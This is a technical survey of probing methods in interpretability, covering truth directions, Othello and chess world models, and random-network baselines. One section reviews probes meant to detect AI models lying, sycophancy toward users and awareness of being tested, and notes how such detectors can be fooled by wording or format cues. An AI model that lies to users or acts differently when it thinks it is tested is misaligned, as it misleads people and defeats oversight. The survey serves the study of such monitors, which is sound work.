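*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction in their activations. It used simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Beijing is in China", sorted into collections by topic. An independent 2024 follow-up, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, reported that probes trained and tested on the same collection were more than 97% accurate.

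Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of these statements. Every collection contains as many true statements as false ones, so chance is about 50%. The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance on most collections, for example 46% for the locations of cities and 53% for facts about companies. It was higher for translations from Spanish (65%) and a set of common claims (62%). These results are far below the published accuracy, because a classifier can't tell from the spelling of "Beijing" and "China" that the city is in the country.

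The two collections that compare numbers are an exception, with floors of 99% and 97%. If all the numbers are below a hundred, a statement that ends in "is larger than ninety-eight" is almost certainly false, whatever the first number is. A classifier can learn such patterns without comparing the numbers, and a probe that scores 99% on these statements may have done the same.

A better test is to train a probe on one collection and apply it to another, because wording cues learned from numbers don't help with translations. Garg calculated "transfer floors" by testing the text classifier the same way.

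| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first row, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. This result is the best evidence for the claim, because a probe trained on data about numbers identified correct translations almost perfectly.

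In the last row, the text classifier got every statement wrong because its cue had reversed. A high final number makes a "larger than" statement false but a "smaller than" statement true. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was wrong 93% of the time, so it had evidently learned something about the sizes of the numbers instead of truth. Training on both collections at once removes that cue, which is presumably why the first row looks so different.

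A probe that transfers between topics could still be detecting probability rather than truth, because true statements tend to be more probable as text than false ones. Statements with "not" help to separate the two. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but it contains words that often go together. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported that truth and probability are negatively correlated in the collections of negated statements (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations). A probe that detected only probability would therefore do badly on negated translations, where the actual probes reached 96% and 99%.

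The follow-up trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 collections. Of the probes in the middle and later layers, 36% "recovered" more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new collection. The 80% threshold is easy to pass when the best probe does poorly. If that probe is 60% accurate, random guessing, which is 50% accurate, recovers 83%.

### One truth direction or many?

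In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a general truth direction. They trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model had answered correctly. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed on biology and mathematics. The probes' directions were also far from parallel, with most pairs scoring below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Even probes trained on six of the sets performed substantially worse on the seventh.

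Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly, because a probe trained on one topic can pick up a mixture of general and topic-specific directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, they found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model lied to agree with a user or was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

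The last result could occur even if the network has no general notion of truth. Suppose that it has a separate truth direction for each topic, all at right angles to each other. Adding them up gives a single direction that works for every topic in the mixture. Azizian and colleagues observed something close to this, since training on all seven sets gave about the same accuracy as adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. The harder test is to leave out one kind of truth entirely. The two studies aren't directly comparable on that test, because one concerns whether a given statement is true and the other concerns whether the model's own answer is correct, which may depend on how hard the question is.

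For plain statements of fact, the transfer results of Marks and Tegmark and of Ying and colleagues are good evidence of information that goes beyond wording and is shared between topics. They are much weaker evidence that a truth probe will detect when a model is lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer also depends on the prompt. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to factual questions when the prompt included an instruction to judge truth, but transfer to harder tasks failed.

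### The user's age, gender, education and income

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. They took the results as evidence that a chatbot builds an internal model of its user. The conversations came from language models playing users with assigned attributes, with 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute. "Reading" probes used the activations after a prompt with a question about the user. "Control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's message, and Chen and colleagues steered the model with them.

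Garg trained a text classifier on the same conversations.

| Attribute | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All the reading probes fall within the text classifier's 95% confidence intervals, and all the control probes score below it. The classifier did just as well with only the user's side of the conversation (91–98%), so it didn't depend on how the chatbot adapted its replies. When Garg trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90%. Some of the cues must therefore come from the writing style of the model that played the user.

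U is of little use here because there is little headroom. The reading probe for gender leads by only about two percentage points out of a possible eight, but its U of 0.27 makes this look like modest progress. Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies in such cases.

The comparison doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. They instructed the role-playing models to reveal the attributes, so any competent reader of the conversations, including a network with a rich model of its user, would score near 100%. To distinguish that network from a word counter, researchers would need conversations in which the wording doesn't make the attribute obvious. A probe trained on the existing data could be tested on these conversations without retraining, and it should fail if it relies on word cues.

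### Lies and tests

Researchers often create training data for probes of deception, or of a model's awareness of being tested, by giving the model different instructions. This can make the label very easy to predict from the text.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with a text-only baseline for a related behaviour, telling users what they want to hear. The baseline, a word-count classifier on the responses, reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.97 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.84–0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes scored only 0.01–0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03–0.08 higher for Llama, so most of what they detect is also visible in the responses.

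A classifier that separates liars from honest speakers may be relying on differences unrelated to lying. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) examined language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which some players must conceal their role. Word-based classifiers could tell the roles apart, but they did as well or better at separating ordinary villagers from other players on the honest side, because they were picking up how each role talks.

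One remedy is to build test cases in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applies three such tests to eight published probes for truth, lies or deception. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks obedience instead of honesty will score the wrong answer as more honest. In the other two tests, truth conflicts with the probability of the text or with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions, passed all three, which suggests that the training data accounted for a large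 part of the failures.

Probes sometimes pass such tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for text-only baselines. Those baselines included sentence embeddings from another neural network, which are a much stronger baseline than word counts.

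In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) checked a probe for awareness of being tested by changing the format of the prompts instead of training a text classifier. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions, often multiple-choice, from real users' casual requests. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests and none of the casual requests. After another model rewrote the casual requests as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, which shows that the probe had learned to recognise the layout.

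Devbunova trained a new probe on both formats in both contexts, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. She takes this as a sign that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. But the casual "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, standing in for real conversational tests, while the ordinary requests came from chatbot users. The two sources probably differ in subject and wording, and the new probe could have learned those differences. A text-only classifier trained on the same four groups of prompts would show how much of the probe's success the wording can explain.

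## Othello boards and the part that needs no flipping of discs

In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines what is on every square, so a researcher can build a baseline that leaves out one step of working out the board and see what that step adds. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and every trapped disc flips to that colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn.

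The flips make the board hard to follow. A list of moves shows where the players put their discs, but a disc can change colour several times afterwards.

### A network trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who probed Alchemy and TextWorld.) Each move is one token naming a square, and the four central squares need no token because they are full from the start. The main training set had 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never received the rules, the board or the colour of the player.

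After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to predict whether the square was black, white or empty. With multilayer probes on the seventh layer, the error rate was 26.2% for a network with random weights and 1.7% for the trained one. The difference was much smaller with linear probes, whose lowest error rate at any layer was 26.7% for the random network and 20.4% for the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

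A probe with an error rate of 26.2% gets 73.8% of squares right, which is a lot for a network that has learned nothing. Most of this comes from empty squares. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, which averages out at about 47% over a full game. Finding them takes no knowledge of the rules, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when the list doesn't mention it. A rule that checked the list and tossed a coin for the colour of each disc would get

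0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735,

or 73.5% of squares right. The probes on random weights do hardly any better, so they may have recovered little more than which squares the list mentions.

### Why linear probes failed on colours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work very well on the same network if the labels change. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black, white or empty. Garg calls the second label "theirs". The best linear probe got 75.0% of squares right with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones.

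The new labels suit the network's task, which is to predict moves for both players. The rule for a legal move is the same for both once their colours are swapped, so tracking whose disc is where is enough to apply it, without a separate version for each colour.

To turn ownership into colour, a probe also has to know whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
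| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe can't compute it. If the probe puts a positive weight on m to predict "black", it will be right on black's turns and wrong on white's. A multilayer probe can learn the product, which would explain why it succeeded with the old labels.

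The linear probes failed because of the choice of labels, and the activations do represent the board linearly. Nanda and colleagues present this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Their paper also includes a probe on a network with random weights, but its accuracy is only 34–37%. That is far below the 73–74% implied by the earlier error rates, and below the 47% that comes from always answering "empty". A trained probe should at least learn to give the most frequent answer, so the low score probably reflects a problem with the probe's training or a difference in scoring. Using it as the baseline would greatly exaggerate the benefit of training the network.

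### A board on which nothing flips

Garg asked how much of the board a classifier could predict from simple facts about the moves, without simulating any flips. This gives a series of nested baselines. The figures below are for the black, white and empty labels.

| Information available to the classifier | All squares | Occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "empty") | 46% | 0% |
| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 39% |
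| Also: whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the latest move | 66% | 47% |
| Also: whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 80% | 64% |

The baseline reaches 62% because squares near the centre fill up early and squares near the edge fill up late, so the move number and position are often enough to guess that a square is empty. Nanda and colleagues had computed nearly the same baseline by choosing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game, and got 61.8%.

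The last row describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A classifier with this information knows exactly which squares are empty, and these make up 46% of the total. It gets 64% of the other 54% right, so its overall accuracy is

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 = 0.81,

which matches the reported 80% apart from rounding. Of the improvement over the previous row, about five percentage points come from finding the remaining empty squares and about nine from predicting colours better.

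An accuracy of 64% on occupied squares is modest, since guessing between black and white at random would get 50%. Discs flip so often that who placed a disc is only a weak clue to its present colour. The classifier can improve on that clue without tracking the game, because it can also use the disc's age and position. For instance, a corner disc can never flip, because no line has squares on both sides of it.

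### The probes against the no-flip floor

Garg trained new probes on the published Othello-GPT network and tested them on the same positions used to compute the floors. The headroom between the no-flip floor and perfect accuracy is due entirely to flipped discs, and the next table shows how much of it each probe recovers. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on occupied squares that is consistent with the overall score, assuming the probe classifies all the empty squares (46% of the total) correctly.

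| Probe | Labels | All squares | Share of headroom | Occupied squares, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.5% | −0.30 | 53% |
| Multilayer | Black, white, empty | 89.2% | 0.45 | 80% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | 0.92 | 97% |
| Multilayer | Mine, theirs, empty | 98.5% | 0.92 | 97% |

The linear probe for colours does worse than a classifier that never flips a disc. If the probe finds all the empty squares, it gets only about 53% of the discs right, which is close to chance. We would expect this if the activations record ownership and the probe can't convert ownership into colour.

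The 80% floor comes from a set of decision trees, which can learn much more complicated rules than a linear probe, so Garg repeated the comparison with linear classifiers throughout. The floor for colours fell to 76.2%, still above the probe's 74.5%. Garg also gave one linear probe both the no-flip information and the activations. Adding the activations changed the accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7% for colours, but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% for mine and theirs.

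The second result also counters Mitchell's worry that the probe works out the board from a compressed list of moves. A linear classifier given a clean record of who played where and when gets about 81% of squares right. The linear probe on the activations gets almost 99%, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to track the flips.

### What the smaller training set changes

The multilayer colour probe's 0.45 share of the headroom understates the original result. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, whereas the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues needed around 100,000 training samples to converge. Garg therefore treats the new probes' accuracies and shares of the headroom as lower bounds.

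The difference is large for this probe. With the original error rate of 1.7%, its accuracy would be 98.3%, and its share of the headroom would be roughly

(0.983 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.92.

This assumes that the floor would be about the same on the original test positions, which also came from random games. The 2022 paper's multilayer probe recovered most of what the flips add, so the 0.45 is not a fair measure of that paper's results.

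The smaller training set lowered the accuracy of the linear probe for mine and theirs only slightly, from 99.6% to 98.6%. A linear probe only has to find a direction that already exists in the activations. The multilayer probe for colours presumably has to learn how to combine ownership with the player's turn, separately for each square, and 4,700 positions may be too few for that.

More data might not lift the linear colour probe above every simple baseline. The lowest error rate for this probe in the 2022 paper corresponds to an accuracy of 79.6%, which is about three points above the linear baseline but only matches the decision-tree baseline. Nanda and colleagues got 75.0% with this kind of probe, close to the newer figure, and none of the three papers explains why that is almost five points below the 2022 result. None of these accuracies is evidence that the network tracks flips.

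The stricter baseline removes the apparent support from a linear probe for black and white, but it also shows that the network's linear representation of "mine" and "theirs" captures far more than the moves themselves. A classifier that guessed at flips with rough rules, such as flipping any disc between the newest one and its nearest ally, would score higher than one that ignores flips, but it would already be doing part of the computation that the claim is about.

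The no-flip floor of 80% also applies only to random games, and it may differ for human games because strong players don't choose their moves at random. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games between human players, and its best multilayer probe got 90.6% of squares right. If the floor for these games were also 80%, that accuracy would be about halfway from the floor to the ceiling.

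### Probing for the flips themselves

A researcher can also remove the easy squares by choosing a different property. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which discs the latest move had flipped. Since most squares don't flip on any given move, they reported F1 instead of accuracy. F1 rose from 75% at the first layer they tested to 97% at the sixth. A baseline that always predicts "not flipped" would get an F1 of zero for flipped discs. One that uses the rule that flipped discs must lie in a line with the latest move would do better. Its score would be a useful comparison, but seems unlikely to come near 97% without information about the discs' colours.

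Average accuracy hides some weaknesses in how the network represents the board. Li and colleagues grouped squares by how long they had been in their current state. Moderately sized multilayer probes were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or had stayed the same for a long time. This suggests that the network takes some time to update its representation of a square and later partly loses that information.

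Nanda and colleagues found that their linear probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. By then, many discs have flipped several times, and few squares are empty, so the easy cases contribute less. From about the middle of the game, the network also sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once almost every empty square is a legal move.

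Requiring the probe to get every square on the board right would be a harder test. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get the whole board right 77% of the time, and the original multilayer probe, with 98.3%, would do so 33% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would raise both percentages.

### Later Othello studies

Chawla and colleagues provide the best test of flips among the later studies because they use squares where the same moves produce different colours under two sets of rules. In one modified game, a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line. A baseline that never flips discs gives the same answer for both games, so it is wrong about one of them on every such square. In a network trained on both games, linear probes for the modified game became less accurate on these squares as the game went on.

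Another game used by Chawla and colleagues removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. On lists of moves that are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello, probes for the ordinary board were about 99% accurate, but probes for the modified board were only about 67% accurate. Long lists of this kind almost never occur in random play of the modified game, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network treats such a list as ordinary Othello. The gap between the two scores supports this, but the 67% is hard to interpret by itself because it includes squares that are empty under both sets of rules.

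Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard also matched activations across models without paired examples, with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

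The replication is good evidence that learning to play legally doesn't depend on one type of network. But matching activations is a weaker test of whether the networks track the board than comparison with the no-flip floor. Two networks could have closely matching activations even if both recorded only who had played where and ignored every flip. Legal-move rates are more relevant, because legality depends on the discs' current colours. A comparable baseline would be the legal-move rate of a player who remembers every move but never flips a disc.

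Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs that Othello-GPT represents the rules. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next and used this to detect illegal moves. The detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did better on moves to empty squares that trap no discs (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%).

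Beating chance is easy for both kinds of violation. A move to an occupied square repeats a token already in the list, so checking for repeats would catch every one. Some moves that trap nothing are also easy to spot, because a move to a square with no disc next to it is illegal whatever the colours are. Cao and colleagues show that illegal moves can be detected from the activations, but the comparison with chance doesn't distinguish knowledge of the colours from these simpler cues.

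Baselines matter for negative results too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for linear board probes, then removes the directions those probes use and trains new probes. These score 33%, which the paper calls "as good as random" and takes as proof that the network has no second copy of the board. Guessing evenly among the three labels would score one-third, but always answering "empty" would score about 46%. As with the low score for random weights, a retrained probe that can't match a constant answer may have failed to train properly. The experiment would be more convincing if the new probes had reached at least 46%.

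*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also probes Othello boards, but it reports the correlation between predicted and true values. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with the 80% floor.

### Chess

In chess the easy squares are even more common. The game starts with 32 pieces on 64 squares and pieces are never added, so at least half of the board is always empty. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on the written moves of 16 million human games and used linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes, one for empty squares and one for each type of piece in each colour. The best probe was 99.6% accurate on a trained network with 16 layers, compared with 74.7% on the same network with random weights.

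Empty squares alone can't explain the first of these scores. To reach it, the probe would have to get at least 99.2% of the occupied squares right if half the board were empty, and at least 98.4% if three-quarters were. The score for random weights is much less informative, because always answering "empty" would beat it if three-quarters of the squares were empty. Karvonen also gives F1 scores for each type of piece, which keep empty squares from dominating the result.

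Many occupied squares are also easy to predict, because some pieces stay where they started for much of the game. A chess counterpart to the no-flip floor would start from the opening position and record the last piece to land on each square. Written moves such as "Nf3" give the piece and its destination, but usually not the square it leaves, so this baseline would keep a copy of every moved piece on its old square until another piece landed there. The difference in accuracy between the probe and this baseline would measure how well the network works out which piece has moved.

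Even a probe that passed this test might decode a board that the network doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and found that in most of them the board extracted by a linear probe had no causal role in predicting the next token.

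## Comparison with untrained networks and simpler representations

A probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT gets about 74% of squares right, and one on an untrained chess network gets about 75%. These networks had learned nothing, so the probes must have used information from the list of moves. Random weights scramble an input without erasing it, and a trained probe can undo much of the scrambling.

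### How a probe reads a random network

Suppose that an input x is a list of numbers and that a layer multiplies it by a table R of random weights, so the activations are h = Rx. If h is at least as long as x, it is almost certain that some other table A turns h back into x. A linear probe with weights W on the input then has an exact counterpart on the activations, with weights WA:

WAh = WARx = Wx.

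The experimenter doesn't need to work out A, because training on labelled examples finds suitable weights directly. If h is shorter than x, the layer loses some information, but it still tends to keep different inputs apart.

A random layer can even make a property easier to read. No weighted sum of two numbers a and b can express "exactly one of them is high". But if a and b first pass through a layer of two units with random weights, and negative outputs are replaced with zero, a weighted sum of the results can express it for some values of the random weights.

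| a | b | g(0.7a − 0.9b) | g(0.3b − 0.4a) | Exactly one is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A linear probe that divides the first unit by 0.7 and the second by 0.3, then adds the results, gets 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It would take some luck for a two-unit layer to have suitable weights, but a layer with thousands of units will contain many suitable pairs of units. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, trace the idea to Thomas Cover, who showed in 1965 that a classification problem is more likely to have a linear solution after a nonlinear step has spread the inputs over many dimensions, provided that the inputs don't fill the space densely.

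### Word classes from an untrained network

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) measured how well this works on real sentences. Zhang and Bowman used LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and pass a vector from each word to the next. Multilayer probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag" (1,327 tags), which describes how the word combines with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman also varied how many labelled sentences the probes trained on. The table compares a language model trained on 63 million sentences with an untrained LSTM and a rule that gives every word its most frequent tag. For each network, it shows results from the best layer above the word embeddings.

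| Property | Probe training data | Trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 96.9% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| | 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| | 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertag | All | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| | 1% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

With all the data, the untrained network beats the simple rule by more than half as much as the trained network does (56% as much for parts of speech and 64% for supertags). With 1% of the data, the untrained network does worse than the rule.

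Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. An untrained LSTM's vector still identifies the neighbouring words, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the vector, and the untrained network did better than every trained one. The trained networks predicted tags better even though their vectors preserved the words less well, which is good evidence that they had learned something about syntax.

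The amount of probe training data can change which network scores higher. Zhang and Bowman also tested autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. When the probe was trained on all the data, one autoencoder scored 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly below the untrained network's 93.8%. With 1% of the data, the autoencoder scored 82.3% and the untrained network 74.5%. If a paper reports a comparison with random weights for only one amount of training data, readers can't tell how much the result would differ with other amounts.

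### Random encoders for whole sentences

Wieting and Kiela asked how much it helps to train a network to combine the words of a sentence into one vector. They kept ordinary pretrained word embeddings and combined them using three methods with random weights. The simplest multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results. The other two were an LSTM and an echo state network, a similar design in which the influence of earlier words fades.

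On ten standard tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder. These averages slightly favour the random encoders, because Wieting and Kiela took the best of three random encoders on each task, and SkipThought used older word embeddings. Still, most of the performance came from the word embeddings.

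Probes for specific properties show where training helped.

| Property | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.1% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 79.9% |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 49.8% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

The random projection ignores word order, so a probe trained on it can only guess whether two words have been swapped. SkipThought does best at detecting swaps but worst at preserving the words themselves. InferSent does worse than a random network on both.

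Vector size also affects accuracy. Pooling the original 300-dimensional embeddings gave 81.5% accuracy in classifying questions by type, while pooling random projections with 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore advise comparing a trained encoder with a random one that produces vectors of the same size.

### Random-weight controls in recent work

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes on a network that generates candidate drug molecules, then ran the same probes on an untrained copy as a control, with the same 32,054 molecules. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. No property's score differed by more than 0.036, and the untrained copy scored slightly higher on molecular size and weight. The paper concludes that the scores reflect the network's design and the chemical features in its input, and does not interpret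 them as evidence of learned chemistry.

The control doesn't always have this effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models' activations for meaningful features in individual numbers or small groups of them. The average detection score was 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a random copy, where chance is 0.5. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random copy. The paper attributes the random copy's 0.11 above chance to similarities between the input embeddings, which survive random projection.

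A single random copy may be unusually good or bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a formal statistical test with randomised networks as the null hypothesis. It shows that a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Researchers can also randomise only some layers, or use a partly trained network, depending on what they want to rule out. Wieting and Kiela kept the trained word embeddings, which separates what the later layers learned from what the embeddings already contained.

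### What training adds, and what it may add instead of a world model

If the trained and untrained networks have the same design, size, inputs and probe, the difference between their scores measures how much training helped the probe recover the property. Training can help by getting the network to track the situation, but also by making a cue easier to read.

Suppose the coin in a set of coin stories always ends up in the last box mentioned. In an untrained network, the vector at the final token might mix all the box numbers together, so that a linear probe gets 60% right. Training might lead the network to keep the most recent number distinct, because recent words help predict the next one, and raise the probe's score to 100%. The whole 40-point gain would then come from training, even though no part of it came from tracking the coin. Similarly, in Alchemy, nearly all of the ten-point gap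 between the pretrained and random networks came from unchanged and emptied beakers.

The untrained baseline can't replace a text-only classifier or a separate score for hard cases. It also can't show that a trained network lacks a property, because training may discard information about the input words that a random network preserves.

Kutluozen and colleagues found that other measurements can separate random networks from trained ones more clearly than a probe's score can. They compared networks of the same width in a simulation with a few known properties. These properties accounted for nearly all of the variation in activations in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but for much less in random networks. However, the trained networks had learned to output these properties, so the test is easier to pass there than in a language model.

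### The same information in every network

The success of random networks is less surprising in light of an argument by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R the network's representation of it. The mutual information between T and R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in advance and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The argument has three steps:

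1. The network computes R from S alone, so R can't contain more information about the label than S does. This is the data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had applied to successive layers.
2. If no two sentences have the same representation, then R identifies S. In principle somebody could look up the sentence and work out the label from it, so R can't contain less information than S either.
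3. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S).

The assumption in the second step is mild if we ignore rounding, because two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same list of real numbers. The argument doesn't require a trained network. For Othello, it implies that any network whose activations preserve the list of moves contains full information about the board, even if its weights are random.

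Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe is best, however complex, because less accurate probes underestimate the information by more.

Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a vector that ignores the rest of the sentence. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, since in theory they identify both the word and its context. But multilayer probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The theorem rules out the possibility that BERT's vectors contain less information,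 so the probes, trained on limited data, must have failed to learn how to extract it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a representation may make information easier to extract, and they call for a precise definition of that ease. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead conclude from the same theorem that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probes to measure. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but only the original is useful to a reader without the key. Their conclusion seems the better one for claims about world models. If a random network contains information about the board, then containing that information can't be evidence that a network has learned the game.

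### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed such a measure. It limits the reader to a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let f[x](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct label y after receiving x. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family:

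H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V.

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty from receiving X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, if a coin is equally likely to be in each of four boxes, the initial uncertainty is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. Suppose the best linear probe gives the correct box a probability of 93.6% in every story. The remaining uncertainty is −log₂(0.936), or about 0.1 bits, so the activations contain about 1.9 bits of linearly usable information.

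If V includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, which computation cannot increase, by the data-processing inequality. If V is smaller, computation can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message makes more of its information usable to a human reader. The random layer in the table of a and b also increases usable information. If all four combinations are equally likely, a linear probe can extract no information from a and b about whether exactly one is high, but it can extract a full bit from the two random units. An increase in usable information is therefore evidence of computation, but not necessarily of learned computation.

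The measure also works for quantities. With linear predictions and squared error as the penalty, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the property, so the published R² scores for places and dates already measure it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. The colours of Othello discs are an example for linear probes, which can read whether a disc belongs to the current player but can't combine that with whose turn it is to work out the colour.

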